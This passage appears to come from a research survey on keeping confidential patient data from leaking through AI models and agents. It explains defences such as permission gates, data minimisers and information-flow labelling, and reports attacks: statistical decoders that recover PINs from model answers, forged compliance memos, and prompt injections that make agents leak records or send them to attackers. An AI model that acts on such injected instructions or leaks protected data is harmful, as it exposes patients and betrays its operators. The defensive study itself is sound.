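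Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, where stricter instructions reduced the leak. Accuracy in the five-way test fell from 79% with the standard instruction to 60% when they told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, and to 44% when they warned it of an audit for leaks. The results may differ because Fairoze and colleagues' policy adds more ways in which the model must not reveal the code, while Bhardwaj and colleagues' instructions address how the secret influences the answer.

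Avoidance can't be the whole explanation, because the violin story moves towards its secret. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model not to mention a word can make that word more likely immediately afterwards, although GPT-OSS-20B was an exception. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that a forbidden concept remained easy to detect in the internal states of small open models even when the answer avoided it. A model therefore has the concept available while it chooses its words, and its answer may lean towards the secret or away from it.

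### What an attacker needs

The attack on the proprietary models assumes that the attacker knows the secret's length, because the decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. It also assumes that the instructions mark a particular value as confidential. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a general request for discretion gives the model no specific value to suppress. However, Gemini leaked the PIN in the memory file when the instruction covered the whole file.

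Training the decoder takes many requests, but the attacker can send them to the public version of the model, where the clinic won't see them. For two-digit codes, 10,000 requests cost between $3 and $523, depending on the model. The four-digit attack on Opus took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. An attacker pays this once for each model and can then use the decoder against anyone who runs that model. Bhardwaj and colleagues' method needs far fewer answers, but it requires the model's weights and a close approximation of the prompt.

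A realistic context makes the attack harder for some models. When the code was one line in a memory file that also contained a biography and several other numbers, exact recovery of two-digit codes fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4. For Gemini, it was 54% in the simple context and 60% in the realistic one.

At the clinic, a field marked "in therapy: yes/no, confidential" would be a fairly good target for these attacks because it has a name and only two possible values. The therapy notes are free text, which Fairoze and colleagues didn't try to recover. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads may also cause a much larger leak. The researchers extracted full social security numbers from a test agent this way.

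### Defences and their costs

Stricter instructions are the easiest defence to apply, but their effect is hard to predict. In the story experiment, telling models to avoid every association with the secret cut the number of words the guesser could name from 45 of 210 to 2. But under the same instruction, when the guesser had to choose between two stories, it picked the wrong one most of the time for nearly every model. Anyone who knew about the instruction could reverse the guesser's choices and recover most of the information.

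Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a different word. For Llama 4 Maverick, detection of the real secret dropped to 51%, about chance, while the decoy became detectable in 71% of cases. The decoy didn't work for Sonnet.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' filtered lists show that a filter that looks for the secret or something close to it doesn't help much. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) uses probabilities instead. It calculates the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and checks whether that average is more typical of answers written with the confidential system prompt or without it. If the answer seems to depend on the prompt, PromptKeeper discards it and has the model answer again with a harmless dummy prompt.

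The filter gives a new answer instead of refusing, because a refusal can reveal the secret. Suppose a prompt contains a word limit of 100, and a user asks the model to repeat sentences with different limits. If the filter blocks only the sentences with numbers near 100, the user learns the limit from the refusals.

Jiang and colleagues tested how closely the text an attacker recovered resembled the real prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity score was 91.0 without protection, 90.0 with an added secrecy instruction, and 73.1 with the PromptKeeper filter, nearly the same as the 73.2 measured when the model had no confidential prompt. They didn't test the statistical attacks on unrelated answers. The filter needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. It also needs new reference measurements for each prompt, which would be expensive for a clinic that loads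 a different patient record into almost every conversation.

Another defence adds random noise to the model's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues added it to the scores of the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. They recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise and none with strong noise. But the model ran at a lower numerical precision in the tests with noise, so the noise may not account for the whole improvement. The noise also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 6% at the moderate level and 24% at the strong level. Adding the same moderate noise to every token more than doubled it.

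A system can also limit the secret's influence directly. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) runs the model with and without the sensitive words, then blends the two sets of probabilities so that the result stays close to the version without them. In tests on paraphrases of court documents, an attacker had to pick the missing words from five options. The attacker's best success rate fell from 63% to below 30%, where chance would give 20%. Deleting the sensitive words beforehand worked about as well.

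The clinic can also reduce the variety of the assistant's answers. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical and accuracy fell to chance. A booking confirmation with fixed wording should be similarly safe, as long as the choice of form doesn't depend on the secret. But fixed wording is little use for a letter that has to explain a patient's treatment.

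### Notes about what the model removed

Some unintended disclosures are visible without statistical analysis. Suppose a doctor uses an AI assistant to draft a letter to Mrs Lindqvist's employer, then asks it to remove the reference to dialysis. The assistant does so, but adds at the top, "I've removed the mention of dialysis." If the doctor forwards the whole reply, the employer learns what the edit was meant to hide.

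Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, use the term "revision traces" for statements in a revised version that describe the edit. They found 26,753 revision requests in public collections of chatbot conversations, and 8.8% of the new versions contained such a trace. One assistant deleted a password from a configuration file but repeated the password in a comment describing the deletion.

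They also built 100 tasks in which a user asks for an item to be included and later withdraws it. Across six models, 57% of replies in ordinary conversations and 50% of replies by agents described the edit. Most of these descriptions came before or after the document, and the rates within it were 5% for conversations and 14% for agents. A reader who saw only the finished reply could identify the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases.

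A refusal can also reveal a secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 trials in which a model had a protected value in its context and received a request designed to extract it. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which quoted it while refusing to reveal it.

Revision traces are easier to remove than statistical ones. When Zhang and colleagues told models that the recipient would see the entire reply, the share of replies with a trace fell from 60% to 36%. Asking for the document alone, without notes or explanations, reduced it to about 28%. A filter that deleted sentences about the edit worked better, cutting recovery of the withdrawn item from 13.7% to 1.3% in conversations and from 13.4% to 3.1% for agents, with little loss of necessary content. But the filter used a list of the withdrawn items and other names for them, which the clinic would have to compile from the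 drafting conversation.

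## Checking permission before the model sees a document

A model can't reveal a record it never received, so a clinic can put an ordinary program between the model and the stored records that controls which documents the model receives. Privacy Conductor, the system from Thornton and colleagues, works this way.

### Roles, attributes and assignments

Organisations controlled access to records long before language models existed. In role-based access control, permissions are assigned to a job, and people get them by holding that job. Attribute-based access control is more general, because a rule can use any property of the person, the document or the circumstances, such as the time of day.

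In a clinic, roles alone would let any doctor open any patient's chart, so Privacy Conductor also checks assignments, its list of which staff are responsible for which patients. An attribute-based system could express the same rule, and Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism isn't new. Their contribution is to keep both the model and the wording of a request out of the decision.

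### From query to delivery

A request goes through five steps:

1. The assistant sends a query on behalf of the person asking.
2. A search component finds documents that might match and returns only their identifiers.
3. A program called the gate permits or refuses each identifier. It reads the person's role and assignments and the document's label, but never the document.
4. The software fetches the permitted documents.
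5. It adds them to the model's context.

Only two fields of the label affect the decision: the list of permitted roles and the sensitivity tier. There are seven tiers, including "public", "financial" and "clinical sensitive". For a person r whose current role is ρ, and a document d, the gate's rule is:

$$\mathrm{permit}(r,d)=\mathrm{valid}(\rho)\wedge\rho\in\mathrm{roles}(d)\wedge\big(\neg\,\mathrm{needs}(d)\vee\mathrm{subject}(d)\in\mathrm{assigned}(r)\big)$$

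Here needs(d) is true if the tier requires an assignment. Every tier does except "public" and "internal", whose documents aren't about an individual. A role is valid only in its own setting, so a doctor doing administrative work can't use her medical access.

Suppose a nurse who looks after Mrs Lindqvist asks the assistant for her latest blood results. A doctor who isn't treating Mrs Lindqvist asks for her therapy notes, saying she wants a second opinion and that it's urgent.

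| Check | Nurse, blood results | Doctor, therapy notes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid role in this setting? | Yes | Yes |
| Role on the document's list? | Yes (doctors and nurses) | Yes (doctors only) |
| Assignment needed? | Yes | Yes |
| Mrs Lindqvist among this person's patients? | Yes | No |
| Decision | Permit | Refuse |

The doctor's explanation makes no difference because the gate never reads it. A false compliance memo, which led several models to release data they had been told to withhold, would fail for the same reason. If Mrs Lindqvist does want a second opinion, someone authorized to change the doctor's list adds her to it, and the same request then succeeds.

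However, the gate doesn't fully enforce the clinic's rule 5. It has no separate check for consent, so Mrs Lindqvist's own doctor would get the therapy notes whether or not she had authorised it. The clinic would have to add that check.

When a permission check fails, the system can withhold the document silently or tell the model why. A reason such as "therapy notes, doctors only" could end up in the reply and reveal that the patient is in therapy. Silence avoids this, but if somebody forgot to add a treating doctor to the access list, that doctor might conclude that there are no notes.

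### Why the order matters

Many databases search everything and then remove the results the user isn't allowed to see. The ranking of the remaining results, or the time the search took, may still depend on the hidden documents. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that in widely used database and search software, this information can be enough to reconstruct hidden records or the approximate text of hidden documents.

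Thornton and colleagues decide whether to allow access before fetching a document partly for this reason. But their search component still chooses candidates using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the documents' text. If it returned ten candidates and the permission check removed eight, the short list could give clues about what those eight contained. The researchers didn't measure this effect. The clinic could search only the documents the person is allowed to see, but checking permissions first can make searching a large database much slower.

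### Can a model write the labels?

The test clinic had 105 invented documents and 24 people, including doctors, nurses, billing staff and patients. Each person requested every document, making 2,520 requests. According to hand-written labels, 259 requests should succeed and 2,261 should fail, and the gate handled all of them correctly. This confirms that the code follows its rules, but not that the rules are good, because the same labels define the correct answers.

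Thornton and colleagues then had models write the labels. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and full text, along with definitions of the tiers and general guidance, such as that billing staff should get financial records. The gate then decided the same 2,520 requests using the new labels. The table's last column shows how many decisions varied when a model labelled the same documents five times.

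| Model | Tier correct | Access list correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Same, without extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
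| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

An access list counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right roles. This standard is strict, but the errors still had serious effects. Although GPT-5.4 wrongly released the fewest documents, it blocked 100 of the 259 requests that should have succeeded, which would make the assistant nearly useless for many staff.

The models did better on tiers because the tier mostly follows from the kind of document. The models had each document's type, and 19 of the 21 types in this collection had only one tier. But an access list records a decision. Two clinics could hold identical blood results and disagree about whether a billing clerk may see them, and nothing in the results would show what either clinic had decided. When Thornton and colleagues restored the hand-written fields one at a time, they traced every wrongful release to the access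 list.

Repeating the labelling didn't help much. Using Opus 4.8's labels led to between 34 and 57 wrong releases in each of five runs. A majority vote over the five runs reduced this to 33, but for Sonnet 5 the vote led to 66 wrong releases, more than any of its single runs. The Claude models ran at their default settings and the OpenAI models at the least random setting available, so the differences in stability are weak evidence of which company's models are better.

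One person's labels served as the standard, and a second person might also have disagreed with some of them. The variation between runs is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on those labels. The collection is also small and artificial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the documents to match existing labels, which probably made them easier to classify than real records. A more detailed rule book might have helped the models, but whoever wrote it would already have made most of the decisions.

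A separate test used 214 transfers of information from real HIPAA court cases. It had no gate, so the models judged directly whether the law permitted each transfer, prohibited it or didn't apply. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the courts most often, in 87.8% of cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. Overall agreement is misleading here because a model that never answered "prohibited" could still have reached 90.7%. Twenty prohibited disclosures and one run per model are too few to estimate the error rate closely, but missing about half of them is still a poor result.

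Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive fields while an accountable person approves the access list. They haven't tested this arrangement, but it fits their results.

### Selecting the minimum for a task

The permission check gives the nurse's AI assistant every matching document the nurse is allowed to read, even if she only wants to book a scan. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for a personal assistant that deals with outside companies on its user's behalf.

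Their system uses two models. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and stored data and picks the items the task needs. The second talks to the outside company and has only those items. With U for the user's data, t for the task and q for the company's question, the answer is

$$A(q,\,t,\,M(t,U))$$

The minimiser M doesn't take the question q as an input, so a company can't get more data by rewording its question. If the company legitimately needs other data, the assistant asks the user.

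Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with invented profiles and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. Attackers made up circumstances in which sharing would seem reasonable, including an alien invasion. With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary assistant protected 94% of private items against plain questions but only 45% against these attacks. AirGapAgent protected 97% in both cases. It was less helpful, sharing 89% of the appropriate items in response to plain questions, compared with 99% for the ordinary assistant. Gemini Ultra's scores are probably too high, because it also wrote the answer key.

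The minimiser is a model and can choose badly. In tests, replacing the specific task with a broad description such as "health care" reduced average protection against plain questions from 97% to 69%. The design also assumes that the task and data are trustworthy. That may not be true at the clinic, where a task may begin with an email from a stranger and a patient's record may contain letters from outside.

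The two methods would work well together. The gate would limit what a nurse's assistant can receive, and a minimiser could reduce that to a name, a date of birth and some free times. A mistake by the minimiser could then expose only documents the nurse was already entitled to read.

### Permissions inside the model

Neither method controls what a model learned in training. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) divide the training data into domains, each containing records that require the same credentials. For each domain they train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the main model. Software outside the model checks a person's credentials and switches on only the adapters for that person's domains.

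This is straightforward when everybody has access to one domain, but many people need several. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three solutions:

- "Activate" switches on all the relevant adapters and averages their effects. They interfere with one another, and performance collapses beyond two domains.
- "Merge" combines the adapters' weights in advance. It copes better with more domains, but performance still declines.
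- "Union" trains a new adapter on the data for each combination of domains. It works best but needs the most training.

Ten domains allow up to 1,024 combinations ($2^n$ for n domains), though a real organisation would use far fewer. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered short factual questions with access to two domains. Switching from the wrong adapters to the right ones changed its accuracy by 59 percentage points under Union, 20 under Activate and 18 under Merge.

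To audit the system, Jayaraman and colleagues used membership inference, a way to estimate from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. They tested how well this distinguished the active domain's examples from those of another domain. With one active domain, average scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This is good evidence that the software switches on the right adapter. Switching on the right adapter doesn't prevent it from revealing a restricted fact that also appeared in its own domain's documents.

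*AC-LoRA* also keeps separate adapters, and selects them by the user's permissions and each adapter's similarity to the query. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a secret key selects the adapter. Anyone who steals the key has its owner's access until the operator replaces the key.

Adapters suit broad divisions such as billing and clinical care. To enforce a rule that only Mrs Lindqvist's own doctors may learn about her treatment, the clinic would need a separate adapter for each patient. The clinic would do better to leave facts about patients out of the training data and fetch them through the gate.

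### Where the gate stops

Privacy Conductor labels whole documents, so a billing clerk gets all of a record or none of it. Rule 4 allows her the diagnosis code but not the clinical notes, and a visit report may contain both. The models' errors on tiers were also concentrated in records that mixed clinical and financial material. The clinic could store the codes separately from the notes. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that fetch documents for a model, favours removing forbidden items from each document before the model receives it. But the software that removes them may miss a diagnosis that the doctor described in ordinary words.

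Some permitted answers depend on forbidden information. A receptionist may tell the imaging centre when Mrs Lindqvist is free, but may not see the dialysis schedule needed to work that out. If the gate withholds the schedule, the assistant can't tell which times clash with it. A scheduling program outside the model could read the schedule and return only the free times. A full list of free times would still reveal the three mornings she is unavailable, so the program should offer a single suitable time. Its output also needs its own label because it derives from a restricted document.

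The permission check can't stop the leaks from fine-tuning that Bhatt and colleagues warn about, because the assistant could reveal an old diagnosis without fetching any document. It also doesn't cover text from earlier in a conversation. If a doctor opens a record and a receptionist then continues in the same chat, the model can still see the record, so the clinic should start a new conversation whenever a different person takes over.

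The gate also doesn't control where a document goes after delivery. Thornton and colleagues assume that everyone acts in good faith, and they don't cover what the model writes. So the forged laboratory email could still make the assistant send out blood results that the gate had correctly released to a nurse.

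## Tracking information through an agent's tool calls

To stop the assistant from acting on the forged laboratory email, the clinic's software has to track where information came from and who may receive it. Information-flow control does this by giving every piece of data a label that records who may read it or how far its source is trusted.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. Tools label the data they return. When the model writes something based on several pieces of data, the software gives the result a label at least as strict as the label on each piece. Before every tool call, a program outside the model compares the labels with a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

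### Combining labels

The rule for combining labels comes from Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976. A lattice is a set of labels with an order. Writing $\ell_1\sqsubseteq\ell_2$ means that $\ell_2$ is at least as strict as $\ell_1$, so data may move from the first label to the second. Any two labels have a join, $\ell_1\sqcup\ell_2$, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. (A full lattice also has the opposite operation, but tracking data needs only the join.)

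If a label is a set of permitted readers, fewer readers means a stricter label, and the join contains the people on both lists:

$$R_1\sqcup R_2=R_1\cap R_2$$

The simplest lattice for trust has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and joining them gives untrusted. Software can track both properties by using pairs of labels and joining each part separately.

Microsoft gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see the figures yet. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco. The draft's label is

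$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex, Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply on its own.

The calculation does not depend on the wording of the draft, so it catches a paraphrase of the sales figures as reliably as a quotation. But it also blocks a reply that says only "Thanks, I'll look into it".

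### Two policies

In the basic design from Costa and colleagues, the software keeps one label for the whole conversation. The user's request normally starts as trusted and public. Each tool result then raises the label through a join. Whatever the model writes next inherits that label, because the software can't tell which parts of the context the model used.

Costa and colleagues propose two policies for tool calls:

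- **Consequential actions:** the software allows a call with real effects, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments have the label "trusted".
- **Confidentiality:** the software sends data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If R is the set of people who can read the channel and S the set of people allowed to read the data, then $R\subseteq S$.

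Either policy would stop the attack in the forged laboratory email. Once the assistant has read that email, the conversation is untrusted, so the first policy blocks any outgoing email. The second blocks the email sending the results to the attacker, because the attacker's address isn't on the list of people who may read them.

With the first policy alone, outside text couldn't cause the assistant to send a patient's results to the wrong person, though the assistant could still do so by mistake. This protection from outside influence is a form of robust declassification. With the second policy alone, an injected instruction could still make the assistant send a permitted message that nobody had asked for. Using both policies gives the strongest protection, but in this basic design the assistant then can't book an appointment after reading a patient's email.

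### Hiding data from the model

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' full system, avoids some of these blocks by keeping data away from the model that plans the work. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to use two models:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation.
2. It adds a field to the conversation if this wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter. Otherwise it stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as #read_emails_0.body.
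3. The planning model can put that name in a later tool call. The software fills in the contents, with their original label, and checks the policy.
4. If someone has to read the contents, the planning model can send a question about the variable to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.
5. The planning model can also ask to see a variable, and the conversation then takes on its label.

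Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of the latest three emails. The planning model fetches them, has the isolated model summarize them and sends the resulting variable to the doctor, without reading any of the text. Instructions in a malicious email could still make the isolated model write an empty summary, but they couldn't change the recipient or add another tool call.

This doesn't work if the next step depends on what an email says. To decide whether to create a calendar entry, for example, the planning model has to know whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to a yes or a no by allowing only tokens that fit the format, and it adds the type of answer to the label:

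$$\text{yes/no}\;\sqsubseteq\;\text{choice from a list}\;\sqsubseteq\;\text{free text}$$

A choice from k options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, while free text has no fixed limit, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. For example, the clinic could let the answer to "Does this email ask for an appointment?" start a booking. An attacker could still start unwanted bookings. Many small answers can also add up to a large leak, so the clinic would need to limit how many questions the assistant asks.

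### Results for FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless on inspection, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
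|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

When policies were enforced, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap grew to 16 points. The basic agent did better on travel tasks because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data helped little.

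These models date from 2024, and the improvement with o1 suggests that current models would make fewer mistakes with variables. But a better model still can't complete a task that the policy forbids. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

The test's set-up partly explains why no attack succeeded. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a clinic has to choose its labels before it knows where an attack will come from. The tested version also hid only untrusted data, not confidential data, and left out the restrictions on answer types.

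Hiding data can also lead to poorly informed decisions. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so GPT-4o judged by the amounts and changed the password. The change counted as a success and broke no policy.

### Writing the whole program first

FIDES lets the model choose each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. CaMeL, another system from 2025, has the model write a complete program from the user's request before it reads any other data. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks the labels. Text in an email can change a value the program uses but can't add a step.

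For Mrs Lindqvist's scan, the program might look up her record, find a free time and email the imaging centre. If the centre then asks for a referral number, the program has no step for supplying one. According to Stanley and colleagues, CaMeL can't revise its plan in such cases, which is probably why it completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns.

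CaMeL relies on the user's request and on the model that turns it into a program. If a receptionist pastes the forged email into her request, the attacker's words become part of the trusted input.

### Permissions for each item and recipient

Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for a harsher case, in which an attacker can read the prompt and control everything the model writes. The model writes a plan in a small language of tool calls and if-statements. A separate interpreter runs the plan and tracks named items, such as "date of birth", through every step.

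Before each call, the interpreter checks whether the user has allowed this item to go to this recipient. If it finds no saved answer, it prompts the user and can save the reply for later tasks. The model's provider also counts as a recipient. When a plan needs the model to process a result and write the next plan, GAAP checks whether the model is permitted to see that result, and the new plan inherits the result's labels. GAAP also records what it discloses, so it can recognise an item that an outside service sends back later.

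Unlike FIDES, GAAP tracks what an outsider could learn from which branch a plan takes. If a plan emails one of two companies depending on a diagnosis, both possible emails get the diagnosis's label. If the interpreter blocks a call, it returns an error with the same label and continues the plan, so the rest of the plan doesn't reveal the secret.

GAAP depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. Someone has to specify, for instance, that the recipient of an email can read its text, or that a food-ordering service returns the list of dishes but never the password. Without these descriptions, GAAP has to use worst-case assumptions, and may ask the user whether to share the entire file system with everyone the email server can reach. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will maintain a public library of descriptions.

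GAAP blocked every disclosure in tests of seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6-Sol. Without protection, each kind of attack succeeded on at least one task. A second model acting as a judge let five kinds through at least once, and so did Conseca, which has a model write a policy for each task.

GAAP completed two fewer of these tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, but both results rely on the assumption that the user approved every disclosure. GAAP also raised the average time per task on these two benchmarks from 28 to 188 seconds, and the model bill from $28 to $81.

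Saved permissions reduced questions to the user from 3.8 per task to 1.5. That is still a lot for a busy receptionist, who may start approving requests without reading them. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an injected instruction could still make the assistant cancel an appointment, as long as this disclosed nothing the user hadn't permitted.

### Programs that have to pass a type check

A compiler can reject some forbidden actions before they run. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes its programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it can have. The paper's system, ELBA, runs a program only if it has the required type. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

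One of their examples is an agent that compiles bibliographies and must take every entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of the type "Trusted Bib", and only the DBLP lookup can create them. The model can sort and filter entries freely, but a program that writes an invented entry fails the check. In 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. For booking details, the clinic could use a similar type that only its booking component can create.

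ELBA controls information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while a program runs and stops the program if it attempts a forbidden operation. An ELBA program can start a second agent to read untrusted data and keep that agent's result sealed in a labelled value. Unlike FIDES's isolated model, the second agent can use tools, but only within the limits set for the first agent.

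Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four recent models. With policies enforced, ELBA completed between 8 and 10 tasks and CaMeL between 4 and 6. Without policies, ELBA completed between 14 and 18 and CaMeL between 13 and 17. Every model resisted all 105 standard attacks even without policies, so the test couldn't show whether the policies added protection.

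The researchers therefore simulated an injection that always diverts the agent. Whenever an agent read an injected instruction, their software deleted the agent's real task and left only the attacker's text. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### What each system has to trust

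All four systems need a correct program to enforce the rules. They differ in what else has to be right:

| System | How the model plans | What the clinic has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | One step at a time | The labels, the policies, and the model's decisions while it has seen only trusted data |
| CaMeL | One complete program in advance | The user's request, the model that writes the program, the labels and the policies |
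| GAAP | A plan that it can replace as results arrive | The descriptions of the tools and the user's decisions about permissions |
| ELBA | Typed programs, which can start further agents | The compiler, the tool library, the labels and the policies |

GAAP has few trusted parts, but its guarantee is narrower because it isn't designed to stop an attacker from changing what the agent does. ELBA's designers made the Slack comparison with CaMeL and wrote the ELBA policies used in it.

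Labels can be wrong in any of these systems. For example, Costa and colleagues suggest using an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it, but someone may already have forwarded it to others. A label that lists only readers also leaves out the purpose of a disclosure. The clinic's first rule lets an imaging centre have a date of birth to arrange an appointment, but a label that lists the centre as a reader would permit disclosure for other purposes too.

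### When labels spread too far

A receptionist asks an AI assistant to check Mrs Lindqvist's record and then, in the same conversation, to email a plumber about a blocked sink. Because the conversation now contains the record, the software treats all of it as confidential and blocks the email. Researchers call this problem label creep. Storing the record in a variable hidden from the model helps, but only until the model has to read the record.

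The strict label is sometimes correct. When the assistant works out a free time from the dialysis schedule, the label should apply to that time, and the clinic needs a deliberate exception to release it. The strict label is wrong for the plumber's email because the record had no bearing on it.

*Permissive propagation* removes inputs that an answer doesn't need. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first let the model answer from the full context C. They then look for a smaller context C′ with a less strict label that makes the same answer y to the prompt x nearly as likely:

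$$U(y\mid x,C)-U(y\mid x,C')\le\lambda$$

U measures how well the model predicts the answer, and λ is the acceptable loss. If the smaller context passes, the model answers again from that context alone, and the software returns the new answer with the less strict label. In one example, a search for the population of New York returns a trusted page and an untrusted one. The trusted page is enough, so the final answer counts as trusted.

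They tested the method on Llama 2 models. When a question required some of 14 artificial documents, the method identified exactly the right combinations in 86% of cases. On news articles, the smaller model improved the label for 57% of the questions where this was possible, but 23% of its improvements left out a source that the answer needed.

Such a mistake makes the answer worse but doesn't make its label wrong, because the model writes the final version without the removed document. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as safe even against prompt injection. The choice of what to remove still depends on the removed text, so it could reveal a little, but explicit secrecy does not cover leaks of this kind. The search can also take many extra model runs when there are many different labels.

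Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, try to find the relevant text with a single check. One version uses a second language model to pick out the parts of the conversation that the next step needs. Another applies a small neural network to attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. RTBAS masks the parts that look irrelevant, and if the remaining labels still break the policy, it asks the user.

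Attention scores only partly indicate which data a tool call depends on. In a test on recorded agent conversations, the researchers compared scores for data that a call depended on with scores for data that it didn't. Between 74% and 86% of the scores for unrelated data were below 0.2. For the data that mattered, 14% were below 0.2 with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude, so a cut-off at that level would often discard something necessary. The complete system still stopped all the targeted attacks in AgentDojo and completed only 2% fewer tasks under attack. However, it can't guarantee that the model sees everything relevant, and it leaves doubtful cases to the user, who may approve the wrong one.

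### Measuring influence in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the context intact and measures how much each part of it influences the output. A model turns every token into a list of numbers before processing it. *GIF* calculates how much the next-token probabilities would change if the numbers for a chosen stretch of text changed slightly. A large change means the output carries a lot of information about that stretch.

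The measure is

$$\text{GIF}=\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1+\tau\mu_i)$$

Here $\tau$ is the size of the random changes, and each $\mu_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to changes in one direction. If the output responds in only one direction and $\tau\mu=3$, the result is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit. If it doesn't respond at all, the result is zero.

In one example, an agent has to recommend or reject a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to hire him at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest. In another, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that names a neighbour but leaves out his address. GIF finds no flow from the address, so the software wouldn't have to restrict the comment because of the address.

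Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the measure doesn't underestimate the true flow in the limit of very small changes. Replacing "dialysis" with "no treatment" in a record isn't a very small change, so the theorem doesn't bound what an outsider could learn by comparing those two possibilities. GIF also doesn't determine whether a flow is acceptable, which requires a fixed threshold or another language model.

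GIF detected privacy leaks less reliably than it detected prompt injections. Štorek and colleagues measured how often it ranked a run with a violation above one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they counted the 50 most influential tokens, the averages were 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt injection benchmarks but only 0.75 on AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents disclose private data. The AgentDAM test also favoured GIF, because the private tokens were already identified for the scoring program.

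The measurements can still help a judge model by identifying the most influential passages. Judges given only these passages did about as well as they did with the whole conversation, and sometimes better. On the two prompt injection benchmarks, giving them only the most influential passage cut their token use by 63% to 73%. But a clinic that relaxed its labels based on GIF would be replacing a fixed rule with an estimate, which is hard to justify for therapy notes.

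### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

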